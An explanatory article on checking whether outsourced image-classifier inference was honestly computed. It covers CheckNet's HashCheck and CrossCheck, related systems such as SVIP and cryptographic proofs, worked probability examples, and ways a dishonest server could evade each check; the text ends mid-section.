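# Detecting replayed, random and altered answers from outsourced model inference without specialised hardware

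## Outsourced classification and three ways to return a false answer

*Inference* means running a trained neural network on inputs. In outsourced inference, people or companies send the inputs to someone else's machine, which runs the network and returns the results. They do this because large networks need more computing power than they own. Below, the *server* is the machine or company that runs the model, and the *verifier* is whoever checks the answer, either the model's owner or a customer.

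The verifier sees only the answer, not the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that chatbot users cannot check that a reply came from the model the developer names. A routing service may have substituted another model to save money, or an attacker may have altered the output. *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) addresses the same problem for image classifiers. It defines three ways to return a false classification and tests one low-overhead method against all of them.

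### From image to class

Take a network that sorts photographs of animals into three classes: cat, dog and horse. The verifier sends a photograph as a list of pixel values, and the network passes these numbers through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values that reach it by stored numbers, the *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The last layer has one node per class. The scores at those nodes form the *output vector*. Suppose that an honest run on this photograph gives

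(4.0, 2.0, 1.0)

for cat, dog and horse. The highest score belongs to the cat node, so the class is cat.

Many services convert the scores into probabilities before they return them. The usual conversion is the *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of class i = e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + e^(y_2) + e^(y_3))

Here softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. They are in the same order as the scores, so the predicted class does not change. However, adding 10 to every score would leave all three probabilities unchanged, so a verifier who receives only the probabilities can recover the differences between the scores but not the scores themselves.

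How much the server returns therefore matters to anyone checking it. A single-word answer such as "cat" leaves very little to compare. *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (Canim, Kundu and Payne, 2019) describes a typical service that takes an image and returns softmax probabilities, and CheckNet works on the scores before the softmax. However, *Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues) points out that providers often keep their answers short to avoid revealing more than they must.

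### Replayed, random and altered answers

The table shows the honest answer for the cat photograph and one example of each attack.

| Answer | Scores (cat, dog, horse) | Class | Did the server run the model on this photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | cat | Yes |
| Replay attack | 0.5, 1.5, 5.0 | horse | No |
| Random-output attack | 1.2, 3.1, 0.4 | dog | No |
| Targeted manipulation | 4.0, 4.5, 1.0 | dog | Yes, and then changed a score |

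In a **replay attack** the server returns a valid output vector that it computed on a different input. The vector in the table came from yesterday's photograph of a horse. Taken by itself it has no defect, since a real run of the real network produced it, and the only thing wrong is that it belongs to another picture. (Returning a saved answer for the identical photograph is no attack. A deterministic network would give the same scores again.)

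In a **random-output attack**, the server makes up the scores by drawing each node's value from a distribution that imitates the values of honest runs. A simple test for scores outside the normal range will therefore not detect the attack.

In **targeted manipulation**, the server runs the model honestly and then raises one or more chosen scores above the highest true score. In the table, it raises the dog score from 2.0 to 4.5. It could instead swap the cat and dog scores and return (2.0, 4.0, 1.0), which contains only numbers the network produced.

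A replayed or random vector can give the right class by luck. If the three classes are equally common, a random vector does so about one time in three. A replayed vector does so if yesterday's photograph also showed a cat, which it may well have. The answer still counts as false here because the server did not compute it from the verifier's input, and a verifier who checks only the class will miss it.

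### Lazy servers and adversarial servers

Comiter and colleagues classify the attacks by the server's goal. A "lazy" server aims to be paid for inference without using the computing power. Replayed and random answers both serve that goal, whichever class they return. An adversarial server aims for a particular wrong result, such as a forged identity check that passes. Its natural method is targeted manipulation, which the CheckNet paper calls "hard-working". The name is apt because the server must run the whole model to determine which scores to change, so it saves no computation.

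The type of attack does not reliably indicate the motive. A server with a large store of old output vectors can replay one that has the class it wants, which produces a chosen wrong result with almost no work. Some failures have no motive at all. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* lists "malicious, lazy, or buggy service providers" together, and a verifier cannot distinguish a software fault that returns the previous customer's result from a replay attack.

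A server can also cheat by *model substitution*, which means running the right input through a model that needs less computation than the one it sold. In an example from Canim and colleagues, a supplier advertises a network with hundreds of layers and a very large set of training images, but serves a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier that needs much less computation) trained on a small set. This saves less computation than returning a random answer, but the server is also less likely to be caught because most of its answers will be right.

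Any of these servers may also be *adaptive*, meaning its operator knows or learns how the check works and adjusts the server's answers to pass it. A check that works when the operator is unaware of it can fail against an adaptive server.

### Two meanings of "stale"

Calling a replayed answer stale is ambiguous, because "stale" can describe either an answer that the server computed on another input or one that an outdated model computed on the right input.

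Suppose the owner retrains the animal network in March, but the server keeps using the February weights. For today's cat photograph, it returns (3.2, 2.6, 0.9). The February network did compute this vector from the photograph, and the class is correct. Because that network was a reasonable classifier, a check of whether the output fits the input may well accept the vector. To detect the old weights, the verifier needs a check that depends on the March weights. A replayed vector, by contrast, may come from the newest model but belong to a different photograph.

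Security standards use "fresh" in a sense closer to the second fault. *RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz and colleagues, 2023), an internet standards document on how a device proves its condition to others, defines claims as fresh if they still reflect the device's latest state. Below, "replay" always means returning an answer computed for another input, and using an outdated model counts as model substitution.

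### Why a signature or a one-time number is not enough

Network engineers have a standard defence against replayed messages. The verifier puts a *nonce*, a random number that it will never use again, into the request. The server includes the nonce in its reply and signs the reply with a secret key. If an eavesdropper resends the recorded reply later, the nonce will be wrong and the verifier will discard the reply.

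This works because the attacker in that story is an outsider who lacks the key. In outsourced inference the suspect is the server, which has the key. It can take yesterday's horse vector, attach today's nonce, and sign, producing a new message with a valid signature but old numbers. Birkholz and colleagues make the general point that a correct nonce shows that the sender signed the claims after the verifier created the nonce, but the values in them may be much older. Adding a digest of the photograph to the signed message does not help much either, because the server can sign a false statement that these scores belong to this photograph.

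A signature stops third parties from altering the answer in transit. It also gives the verifier evidence to show a court or arbitrator if a separate check later finds the answer false.

A signature can prove that the computation took place only if the server's owner cannot use the signing key freely. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that can prove which code it ran, meets this condition by keeping the key inside it. However, many small devices have no such processor, as Comiter and colleagues note, and the verifier must trust the hardware manufacturer. Attackers who get hold of the key, or corrupt the factory process that installs it, can forge the evidence.

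Cryptographic proofs avoid the hardware. The server sends a mathematical certificate with the answer, and the verifier can check it without repeating the run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that making such a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original run, because every elementary step requires heavy cryptographic operations. The newest systems have much lower overhead. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proofs for language models that take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference, occupy 106 to 477 MiB, and need 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core to check. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times per graphics processor, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

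Image classifiers are usually smaller, but proving their answers is still slow. Zhu and colleagues cite 88.3 seconds to prove one classification by VGG16, an image network, and every further photograph needs its own proof. Proofs this slow suit a few very important answers, but not a camera that sends a picture every second. By comparison, the part of CheckNet that compares input and output adds about 1% to the arithmetic of inference.

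### What the verifier holds

Cheap checks get by with less, and which of them a verifier can use depends on what it has in hand.

- **The input.** Whoever sent the photograph can compare it with the answer. This is the one thing that owner and customer always share.
- **Secrets planted in the model.** An owner can alter the network before handing it to the server and keep the details private. In CheckNet the owner adds output nodes and does not reveal which of them carry the result.
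- **Labelled examples.** These are photographs whose class the verifier already knows. Canim and colleagues propose that a customer who suspects an intermediary send the same labelled inputs to it and to the trusted supplier it claims to use, and compare the accuracy of the two. That gives evidence about the service as a whole and none about any particular unlabelled photograph.
- **The weights.** With these a verifier can repeat all or part of the run, if it has a machine that is large enough.
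- **A digest of the weights.** This is a *commitment*, a short string that binds its sender to data which the sender can reveal in part later. Anchuri and colleagues have the owner publish one after training. When the server later reveals individual weights, the digest exposes any that differ from the committed ones. Nobody can run the network from the digest alone.

An owner who rents machines to run its own model may hold all five. A customer of a commercial classifier often has only the photograph, the answer and perhaps a few labelled examples. Providers refuse to share weights because the weights are their property. Planted secrets don't help this customer either, because the provider under suspicion would be the one planting them. A published digest helps somewhat, but it only fixes which model the provider must run, and that model may be a poor one.

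Zhu and colleagues therefore bring in a trusted auditor. The auditor measures the model with the provider's cooperation before the service opens, and later examines answers that customers pass on. Customers could not perform this check alone, but both they and the provider must trust the auditor.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate, AUC and soundness error

Most lightweight checks give each answer a suspicion score, and the verifier rejects answers that score above a threshold. The *detection rate*, or true positive rate, is the share of false answers rejected, and the *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of honest answers rejected. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

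Judging a check requires knowing its detection rate, its false alarm rate and how often the server cheats. Suppose a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and a server falsifies 1% of 10,000 answers. The check rejects 90 of the 100 false answers and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15% of the answers it rejects are false.

To compare checks without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold and measure the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two false answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The false answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation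 gives 1. CheckNet's AUC ranges from 0.87 to 0.99, depending on the attack and the network. A check with a good AUC can still have a poor detection rate when false alarms are kept rare, which is the case that matters in practice.

All three figures come from experiments with particular attacks, whereas cryptographers want a limit on the *soundness error*, the highest probability that a false answer passes, whatever the server does. Anchuri and colleagues count an answer as false only if it lies more than a distance δ from the correct one. Under their definition of full soundness, no server strategy can get a false answer accepted with probability above ε, the soundness error. They also define a weaker version, *other-model soundness*, which covers only a server that honestly runs a different model. Their formal analysis supports the weaker version, and they rely mainly on experiments for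 arbitrary cheating.

Solberg derives a soundness error of 2^−103, about one in 10^31, for Sable's interactive proof under standard cryptographic assumptions. By contrast, a detection rate of 95% against random outputs means that 5% of those outputs passed. It doesn't bound the share of false answers that would pass if the server chose them more carefully.

### Catching a server that cheats repeatedly

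A verifier can save money by checking only some of the answers. Suppose it checks a randomly chosen share p of them, that a check catches a false answer with probability d, and that the server returns m false answers. Each false answer is caught with probability pd and escapes with probability 1 − pd. If the cases are independent, all m escape with probability (1 − pd)^m. The probability of catching the server at least once is therefore

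1 − (1 − pd)^m

If p = 0.05 and d = 0.9, then pd = 0.045. The verifier then has a 37% chance of catching the server within 10 false answers and a 99% chance within 100.

Anchuri and colleagues use this effect to argue that a modest chance of detection per query can be enough. A provider that routinely serves a cheaper model will soon be caught, and a penalty can deter cheating even when the risk of detection is small. With a detection probability of pd = 0.045, a fine of more than about 22 times the saving from one false answer makes cheating unprofitable on average.

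The formula holds only if the server cannot tell which answers the verifier will check and the checks succeed or fail independently. If the server finds one kind of false answer that always passes, d is zero for that kind and repeating the check will not help. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) similarly notes that recomputing a random sample of the work provides a security guarantee only with a specified selection rule, a way to bind the server to its intermediate results, and an explicit description of the attacker.

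False alarms accumulate in the same way. With p = 0.05 and a false alarm rate of 5%, an honest server that returns 1,000 answers has a 92% chance of at least one rejection. A single rejection is strong evidence of a false answer only if the check almost never rejects honest answers. Otherwise the verifier has to count rejections and see whether there are more than an honest server would get.

Repetition also helps the verifier much more against a lazy server than against an adversarial one, because a lazy server gains only if it cheats many times. An adversarial server may need to alter only one answer, in which case m = 1 and the chance of catching it in the example is 4.5%. The verifier then has to check every answer, which raises the chance to d but requires a check that takes little enough computation to run each time.

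## Matching a short code of the input with a short code of the output

A check that examines only the output vector will miss a replay, so the verifier needs one that also uses the photograph. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for language models. A user could train a classifier to recognise the right model's internal values, but a server could defeat it by sending stored values from an unrelated input.

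HashCheck is the part of CheckNet that tests whether the answer came from the photograph. The function g computes a *bithash*, a short string of l bits, from the output vector, and f computes one from the photograph. If the server ran the network on this photograph, the two bithashes should nearly match. Similar vectors are meant to have similar bithashes, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely when a single digit of the input changes.

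### From scores to bits

The function g needs no training. The owner fills a table with random numbers, using l rows and one column per output node, and never changes it. For each row, g multiplies every score by the number in its column and adds the products. It writes 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 if it is negative.

Here is a code of four bits for the animal network, with small whole numbers to keep the arithmetic easy:

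| Row of g (cat, dog, horse) | Total for the honest vector (4.0, 2.0, 1.0) | Bit | Total for the replayed horse vector (0.5, 1.5, 5.0) | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| −2, 1, 1 | −5 | 0 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 2, 1, −3 | 7 | 1 | −12.5 | 0 |
| −1, −1, 2 | −4 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The honest vector has the code 1010 and the horse vector has 1101, so they differ in three bits out of four.

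### Why similar vectors get similar codes

For the claim that random projections preserve distances, Comiter and colleagues rely on Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*. The result is easiest to see geometrically. Each row of g defines a flat plane through the origin, and the bit records which side of the plane the vector lies on. Two vectors get different bits only if the plane passes between them. If the numbers in the row come from a normal distribution, every orientation of the plane is equally likely. For two vectors separated by an angle θ,

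probability that one bit differs = θ / 180°

With l rows, the codes of two vectors at an angle θ differ in l × θ / 180° bits on average. For 64-bit codes and vectors 60° apart, the mean is 21.3 bits with a standard deviation of 3.8, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11° in the estimated angle.

The codes preserve the angles between vectors, but not their lengths or the ordinary distances between them. If the server doubles every honest score to (8.0, 4.0, 2.0), no bit changes. The class stays the same, but the softmax probability for cat rises from 0.844 to 0.980. HashCheck therefore does not protect a customer who acts on the stated confidence.

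The table below applies the formula to the vectors from the previous section and adds a replay taken from another photograph of a cat.

| Vector returned | Scores | Four-bit code | Angle from the honest vector | Expected differing bits out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 1010 | 0° | 0 |
| Replay from another cat | 4.4, 1.6, 1.3 | 1010 | 7° | 2.5 |
| Outdated February network | 3.2, 2.6, 0.9 | 1010 | 12° | 4.4 |
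| Raised dog score | 4.0, 4.5, 1.0 | 1010 | 22° | 7.7 |
| Random scores | 1.2, 3.1, 0.4 | 0110 | 42° | 14.9 |
| Replay from a horse | 0.5, 1.5, 5.0 | 1101 | 65° | 23.3 |

### Training f to predict the bits

The verifier has the photograph but not the honest output vector, so it cannot apply g to that vector and must compute the other code from the photograph. In CheckNet, a small network f with one hidden layer does this. The owner runs the large network on a collection of photographs, applies g to each output vector, and trains f to predict the resulting bits from the photograph alone. The large network is unchanged.

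For each bit, f produces a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the bit is 1. Training minimises the *binary cross-entropy*, which for a true bit b is

−[b × ln p + (1 − b) × ln(1 − p)]

Suppose that for the cat photograph f produces 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, while the true code is 1010. The four losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20. The last is the largest because f produced 0.7 for a bit that was 0. Training adjusts the weights of f to reduce the total loss over all the photographs. In use, the verifier rounds each number, so f's code for this photograph is 1011, with one bit wrong.

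Because f makes such mistakes, the verifier has to tolerate some disagreement. It counts the positions where the two codes differ and accepts the answer if the count is at most a threshold, T_h. With T_h = 1, the honest answer passes, since 1010 differs from 1011 in one bit. The horse replay differs in two bits and the random vector in three, so both fail. The other three vectors in the table have the same code as the honest one, so they also pass.

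Training requires photographs paired with genuine output vectors. A model's owner can produce these before handing over the model. A customer of a commercial classifier would have to collect them from the provider it suspects, and would then learn only whether later answers resemble the earlier ones.

CheckNet uses several pairs of functions, (f₁, g₁), (f₂, g₂) and so on, each with its own random table, and an answer must pass every pair. If a random vector passes one pair 3% of the time and the pairs are independent, it passes three pairs about once in 37,000 attempts. Adding pairs also increases false alarms. If each pair rejects 2% of honest answers, three independent pairs reject almost 6%. In practice the pairs are unlikely to be independent, because a photograph that causes an error in one small network will often cause an error in the next.

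### The chance that a random guess passes

Comiter and colleagues prove a result about a server that tries to pass HashCheck without running the model. They treat its code as l tosses of a fair coin, so that each bit matches f's code with probability 1/2. The guess passes if at most T_h bits differ. There are C(l, i) ways to choose which i bits differ, and each of the 2^l possible codes is equally likely. The probability of passing is therefore

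F(T_h; l, 1/2) = [C(l, 0) + C(l, 1) + … + C(l, T_h)] / 2^l

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. In the four-bit example with T_h = 1, this is (1 + 4)/16, or 31%. The five codes that pass are 1011 itself and the four that differ from it in one place.

The CheckNet paper prints a slightly different formula, 1 − F(l − T_h; l, 1/2), which is off by one. The paper defines an attack as successful if *at least* l − T_h bits match, but the formula gives the probability that *more than* l − T_h bits match. For the four-bit example it gives 1/16, which leaves out the four codes that differ in one bit. With T_h = 0 it gives zero, although a server can guess every bit correctly by luck.

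For codes of 64 bits the two versions compare as follows:

| Threshold T_h | Chance of passing under the definition | Chance from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| 24 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 28 | 19% | 13% |

At thresholds of 16 to 24, the error makes the check look two or three times stronger than it is. The threshold itself has a much larger effect, since raising T_h from 16 to 24 makes a random guess almost 800 times as likely to pass. A lower threshold is better for the verifier, but the accuracy of f determines how low it can go.

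### Real output vectors are not coin tosses

The theorem assumes that the server draws its bits evenly and independently. The objections to that assumption here, and the limits on f and on replay detection below, follow from HashCheck's design rather than from measurements.

The function g turns the server's scores into bits. The probability that a bit from a made-up vector matches the corresponding bit from the honest vector depends on the angle between the two vectors, and it is 1/2 only if the angle is 90°. The random vector in the example is just 42° from the honest vector, because all the scores are positive and so all the vectors lie in the same corner of the space. Even if f predicted the honest code perfectly, this vector would pass a 64-bit check with T_h = 16 about two times in three over random choices of g, whereas the theorem gives a probability of one in 26,000. Vectors are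 more spread out when a network's scores are both positive and negative, and a verifier could get a similar effect by subtracting the average honest vector before applying g.

Honest vectors also cluster by class. Most photographs of cats produce a high cat score and similar patterns in the other scores, so their codes are similar. If a ten-class network gave every photograph in a class the same vector, only ten codes would occur. A server that returned one of those ten vectors at random would pass at least one time in ten, however many bits the code had. Real vectors vary within a class, but that variation helps the verifier only if f can predict it from the photograph.

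The proof also assumes that every possible code has some vector that produces it. This holds for almost any random table if the network has at least as many output nodes as the code has bits, as in CheckNet's main tests, which use 100 nodes and 64 bits. It fails for a plain network with ten scores, where a 64-bit g can produce at most about 56 billion of the 1.8 × 10^19 possible codes.

### A small network has to anticipate a large one

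To predict the code of the output vector, f has to compute much of the large network's result for the photograph. f is in effect a small classifier, and small classifiers of this type do poorly on photographs.

Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, measured how well such networks imitate large ones. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which CheckNet's tests also use. The model they imitated was a group of 16 *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. It classified 93.8% of the test photographs correctly. Networks with one hidden layer and no convolution, trained to reproduce its scores, reached 65.8% with 1 million weights and 70.2% with 31.6 million. A million-weight network with one convolutional layer reached 84.5%, so the type of network mattered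 much more than its size.

These student models predicted ten scores rather than a string of bits, so the figures are only a rough guide to how f would perform. An f that cannot distinguish cats from dogs will still predict many bits correctly, because the codes for the two classes share those bits. But if f misclassifies three photographs in ten, the codes of many honest answers will be some distance from its predictions.

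Suppose, as a simplification, that f gets each of 64 bits wrong independently with the same probability, and the verifier wants to reject no more than 5% of honest answers. If f is wrong on 20% of bits, the threshold T_h must be at least 18, and at 18 a random code passes 0.03% of the time. If f is wrong on 30% of bits, the threshold must be at least 25, and at 25 a random code passes 5% of the time. Real errors are likely to be worse, because f gets many bits wrong at once when it predicts the wrong class. Honest answers with very distant codes then become more common, and the verifier must raise T_h further or accept more false alarms.

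A better f is possible. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) reports between 54% and 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for larger networks without convolution, trained on no other data. Pretraining such networks on about 12 million other images raised accuracy to about 95%, above the 93.2% of an ordinary convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10. Using a small convolutional network would be an easier way to improve f. Either change would make f a competent classifier, and the verifier could then simply compare f's predicted class with the server's, which is close to what a later system called Fides does.

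Even with a better f, a server could cheat by training its own small network. After running the large model honestly for a while, it has thousands of photographs with their output vectors, and can train the network to imitate the scores. If that network is about as accurate as f, its answers should pass HashCheck about as often as honest ones do. They might pass more often, because two small networks trained on similar data tend to be wrong about the same photographs. Drawing a new g and retraining f would not stop this, since good imitations of the scores have nearly the right code under any g. HashCheck can therefore expose a server that ignores the photograph far more easily than one that runs only a small network on it.

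### Replays from the right class

CheckNet relies on HashCheck alone to detect replays, because its other check, CrossCheck, looks for signs of tampering and a replayed vector has none. HashCheck's success rate depends on which stored vector the server sends.

With ten equally common classes, a server that replays vectors at random sends one from the right class one time in ten. That vector's code will often be close to the honest code, as with the second cat in the table, whose code differs from the honest one in about 2.5 of 64 bits. If all such replays pass, the detection rate for random replays cannot exceed 90% by much more than the false alarm rate, even if f never mistakes a class. The harm is limited because the customer gets the right class, although it has paid for a computation the server did not run.

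An adaptive server could use a small classifier to guess the input's class and then replay a stored vector from that class. With the million-weight convolutional network that Urban and colleagues trained, the guess would be right for about 84% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Extra bits or extra pairs of functions would not expose the correct guesses, because every g gives similar codes to two vectors a few degrees apart. For the remaining 16%, the server would return a vector from the wrong class, but these are also the photographs that f is most likely to get wrong.

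### Training the output side instead

SVIP, the system of Sun and colleagues, also compares a code of the input with a code of the output, but trains the output side instead of the input side. It is for users who rent computing power to run a language model with public weights and suspect that the server runs a smaller one. Along with the text, the server returns 1,024 numbers that a small network has extracted from the model's last layer. The user computes a label of 128 numbers from the prompt and a secret string of 48 bits. The platform that connects users with servers has already trained another small network to estimate this label from the returned numbers. The user accepts the answer if this estimate is close enough to the computed label.

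In HashCheck, the output determines the code, and f has to predict it from the input. SVIP instead derives the code from the prompt and the secret, and the trained networks recover it from the model's internal values. SVIP's task is probably easier, because the last layer holds a separate list of values for every piece of the prompt and so retains a lot of information about it. The approach would not transfer to a classifier that returns only its output vector, because ten class scores retain very little information about a photograph.

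The platform measures honest answers and sets the threshold at the distance that 95% of them stay within. In Sun and colleagues' tests on five models, the check rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of honest answers. It accepted at most 2.4% of answers from six smaller models, and at most 2.0% when the server made up the internal values at random. A verifier using HashCheck can set T_h in the same way, by measuring how far honest codes lie from f's predictions on photographs kept out of training.

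SVIP's attack tests also show why the input code has to depend on a secret the server does not know. In a version without the secret, the server could compute the label itself and search for 1,024 numbers that led to it. This attack worked 99.9% of the time, and the server did not have to run any language model. A server that knew f and g could attack HashCheck the same way, by computing f's code for the photograph and then solving for scores whose totals have the matching signs. CheckNet's owner therefore keeps both functions private.

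However, a secret becomes less secure the more it is used. Sun and colleagues also used honest answers collected under one secret to train an *adapter*, a network that converts a smaller model's internal values into imitations of the right ones. For one of the models, the adapter needed more than 400 samples before half of its imitations passed. Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the secret every 400 to 600 prompts.

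### Small changes and slightly older models

In describing the training of f, Comiter and colleagues write that any deviation from the true output vector will produce a mismatch between the codes. Later in the same paper they explain, correctly, that HashCheck cannot detect small changes in the scores. A bit changes only when its total crosses zero, and most totals are not close enough to zero for a small change to matter. If the server turns the vector by an angle θ, the probability that all 64 bits stay the same is

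(1 − θ / 180°)^64

For a 1° change, this is 70%. Larger changes alter a few bits, but the threshold that allows for f's errors also allows for those.

Retraining usually changes the scores only modestly, so the same tolerance can let an outdated model pass. The February network's vector is 12° from the March one, so their codes differ in about four of 64 bits, well within a threshold of 16. The owner must also retrain f after every update to the model. Otherwise f will keep predicting the February codes, and the outdated network will pass more easily than the new one.

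The tolerance is most dangerous when two classes are nearly tied. Suppose the honest scores for another photograph are (4.0, 3.9, 1.0), a narrow win for cat. A server that swaps the first two numbers returns (3.9, 4.0, 1.0), which changes the class to dog. The swap turns the vector by only 1.4°, so there is a 60% chance that none of the 64 bits changes. CheckNet relies on CrossCheck to detect this kind of manipulation by hiding several copies of the answer among extra output nodes.

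## Hiding several copies of the answer among extra output nodes

In CrossCheck, the owner gives the network many more output nodes than classes and scatters copies of the answer among them in a secret arrangement. To change the answer from "cat" to "dog", the server has to change most of the copies in the same way without knowing where they are.

### Building the sets

Let N_c be the number of classes, N_o the number of output nodes after the change and N_s the number of copies. The owner prepares the network in three steps.

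1. It widens the last layer from N_c nodes to N_o and leaves all earlier layers alone.
2. It draws N_s *CrossCheck sets*. Each set consists of N_c output nodes picked at random, one for each class.
3. It retrains only the last layer, on the original training photographs, until each set gives the right class by itself.

A node can belong to several sets, standing for cat in one and horse in another. Nodes that belong to no set are decoys. In their main experiment, Comiter and colleagues used 10 classes, 100 output nodes and 30 sets. They compare the retraining to *dropout*, a training method that ignores randomly chosen nodes at each step, because training for one set ignores every output node outside it. They report little or no loss of accuracy. The arithmetic in the last layer and the length of the returned vector are both proportional to N_o, so here they increase tenfold.

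The server receives the whole altered network, which outputs 100 scores, and runs it in the usual way. The owner does not reveal how many classes or sets there are, or which nodes belong to which set.

### The vote

When the output vector comes back, the verifier counts one vote from each set, for the class that the set's highest-scoring node represents. The class with the most votes is the result, and m is the number of votes it received. The answer passes CrossCheck if m is at least a threshold T_c.

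Here is a version of the animal network with ten output nodes and four sets. Node 8 is a decoy.

| Set | Cat node | Dog node | Horse node |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose that an honest run on the cat photograph gives these scores for nodes 1 to 10:

(0.8, 1.9, 3.6, 1.7, 4.4, 4.1, 1.5, 2.7, 3.9, 1.2)

In set A, node 3 has 3.6, node 7 has 1.5 and node 1 has 0.8, so the vote is cat. The vote from each of the other three sets is also cat. The table shows what happens when T_c = 3 and the server changes some of the scores.

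| Change | Votes of A, B, C, D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | cat, cat, cat, cat | Accepted as cat |
| Swap the two highest scores (nodes 5 and 6) | cat, cat, cat, cat | Accepted as cat |
| Raise node 8 to 5.0 | cat, cat, cat, cat | Accepted as cat |
| Raise node 1 to 5.0 | horse, cat, cat, cat | Accepted as cat |
| Raise node 7 to 5.0 | dog, horse, cat, cat | Rejected, since m = 2 |
| Raise node 2 to 5.2, nodes 7 and 10 to 5.0 | dog, dog, dog, horse | Accepted as dog |

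The swap that defeated HashCheck has no effect here, because nodes 5 and 6 both stand for cat. Raising node 7 changes two votes, but to different classes, because the node stands for dog in set A and horse in set B. Some tampering passes without changing the class. For example, if the server raises node 1, the other three sets outvote set A.

To get dog accepted, the server must raise at least three of the four dog nodes and put them in a suitable order. In the last row, node 2 must rank above node 7, or B would vote horse. A server that picks three of the ten nodes at random and raises them in random order succeeds one time in 60.

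### The chance that blind guessing passes

Comiter and colleagues derive a limit on the success of a server that wants one particular wrong class. They imagine that the server raises one node in each set. With no idea which node stands for dog, it picks the right one with probability 1/N_c. If the picks are independent, the number of dog votes follows a binomial distribution with N_s trials, and the probability of exactly k dog votes is

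C(N_s, k) × (1/N_c)^k × (1 − 1/N_c)^(N_s − k)

The server succeeds if it gets at least T_c votes, so its chance of success is the sum of this expression from k = T_c to k = N_s. For the four sets above, with three classes and T_c = 3, the sum is 8/81 + 1/81, or 11%. This is well above one in 60 because the imagined server hits all four sets, whereas three raised nodes often miss some of them.

The formula in the CheckNet paper is 1 − F(T_c; N_s, 1/N_c), where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. This gives the probability of *more than* T_c votes. The paper's acceptance rule also allows exactly T_c votes, so the formula should have T_c − 1 in place of T_c. The table gives both versions for 30 sets and 10 classes. Its last column is the chance that a made-up vector passes for at least one class.

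| Threshold T_c | Chosen class gets at least T_c votes | Printed formula (more than T_c) | Any class gets at least T_c votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.5% | 7.3% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 0.009% | 0.45% |
| 15 | 4 in 100 million | 4 in 1 billion | 4 in 10 million |

The last column matters for a lazy server, which isn't trying to return any particular class. Thirty random votes spread over ten classes will almost always give some class five or more, so a threshold of 5 stops hardly any random answers, even though the theorem's figure for it looks tolerable. With a threshold of 15, random answers almost never pass.

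### Errors in the proof, and a simpler argument

The CheckNet paper derives its bound from three lemmas. Lemma 1 states that a server does no worse if it knows which nodes are in use. The proof compares the number of ways a server can choose g nodes to raise, which is C(N_o, g) without this knowledge and C(N_s × N_c, g) with it. The proof assumes that N_s × N_c is smaller than N_o.

In the main experiment, N_s × N_c is 300 and N_o is 100. For a single raised node, the proof's formulas then give a 30% chance of hitting a dog node without knowledge of which nodes are in use and 10% with it. This is absurd, because the knowledge should not lower the chance. The figure of 300 counts each shared node several times. With 30 random sets, about 96 of the 100 nodes are in use, so learning which ones narrows the choice only slightly.

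Overlap between sets can help the server, although Lemma 2 states that it never does. The lemma's argument is that a node raised for one set may be the wrong node in another, which creates ties like the one between nodes 2 and 7 if the server raises both to the same value. But a shared node can also stand for dog in two sets, and raising it then wins two votes. In a random draw of 30 sets of 10 from 100 nodes, about four nodes stand for dog more than once. The lemma also compares the real network with one that has no overlap, which would need 300 nodes for 30 sets.

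Lemma 3, the binomial formula, still holds because a simpler argument proves it without the other two lemmas. Suppose the server chooses which nodes to raise, and in what order, with no information about the sets. A set that did not already vote dog keeps its vote if it contains no raised node. If it contains one or more, the highest of them decides the vote, and that node stands for dog with probability 1/N_c because the owner assigned classes to the nodes at random. Each such set therefore votes dog with probability at most 1/N_c. The owner drew the sets independently, so their votes are independent even if the sets overlap. If no set voted dog to begin with, the chance of T_c dog votes is at most the binomial sum.

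This argument depends entirely on the server having no information about the sets, and a real server has a good deal.

### What the server can learn

The secret arrangement determines the weights of the last layer, which the server holds. The server can also run the network on its own photographs. If it feeds in twenty pictures of dogs, it will see which output nodes rise in value.

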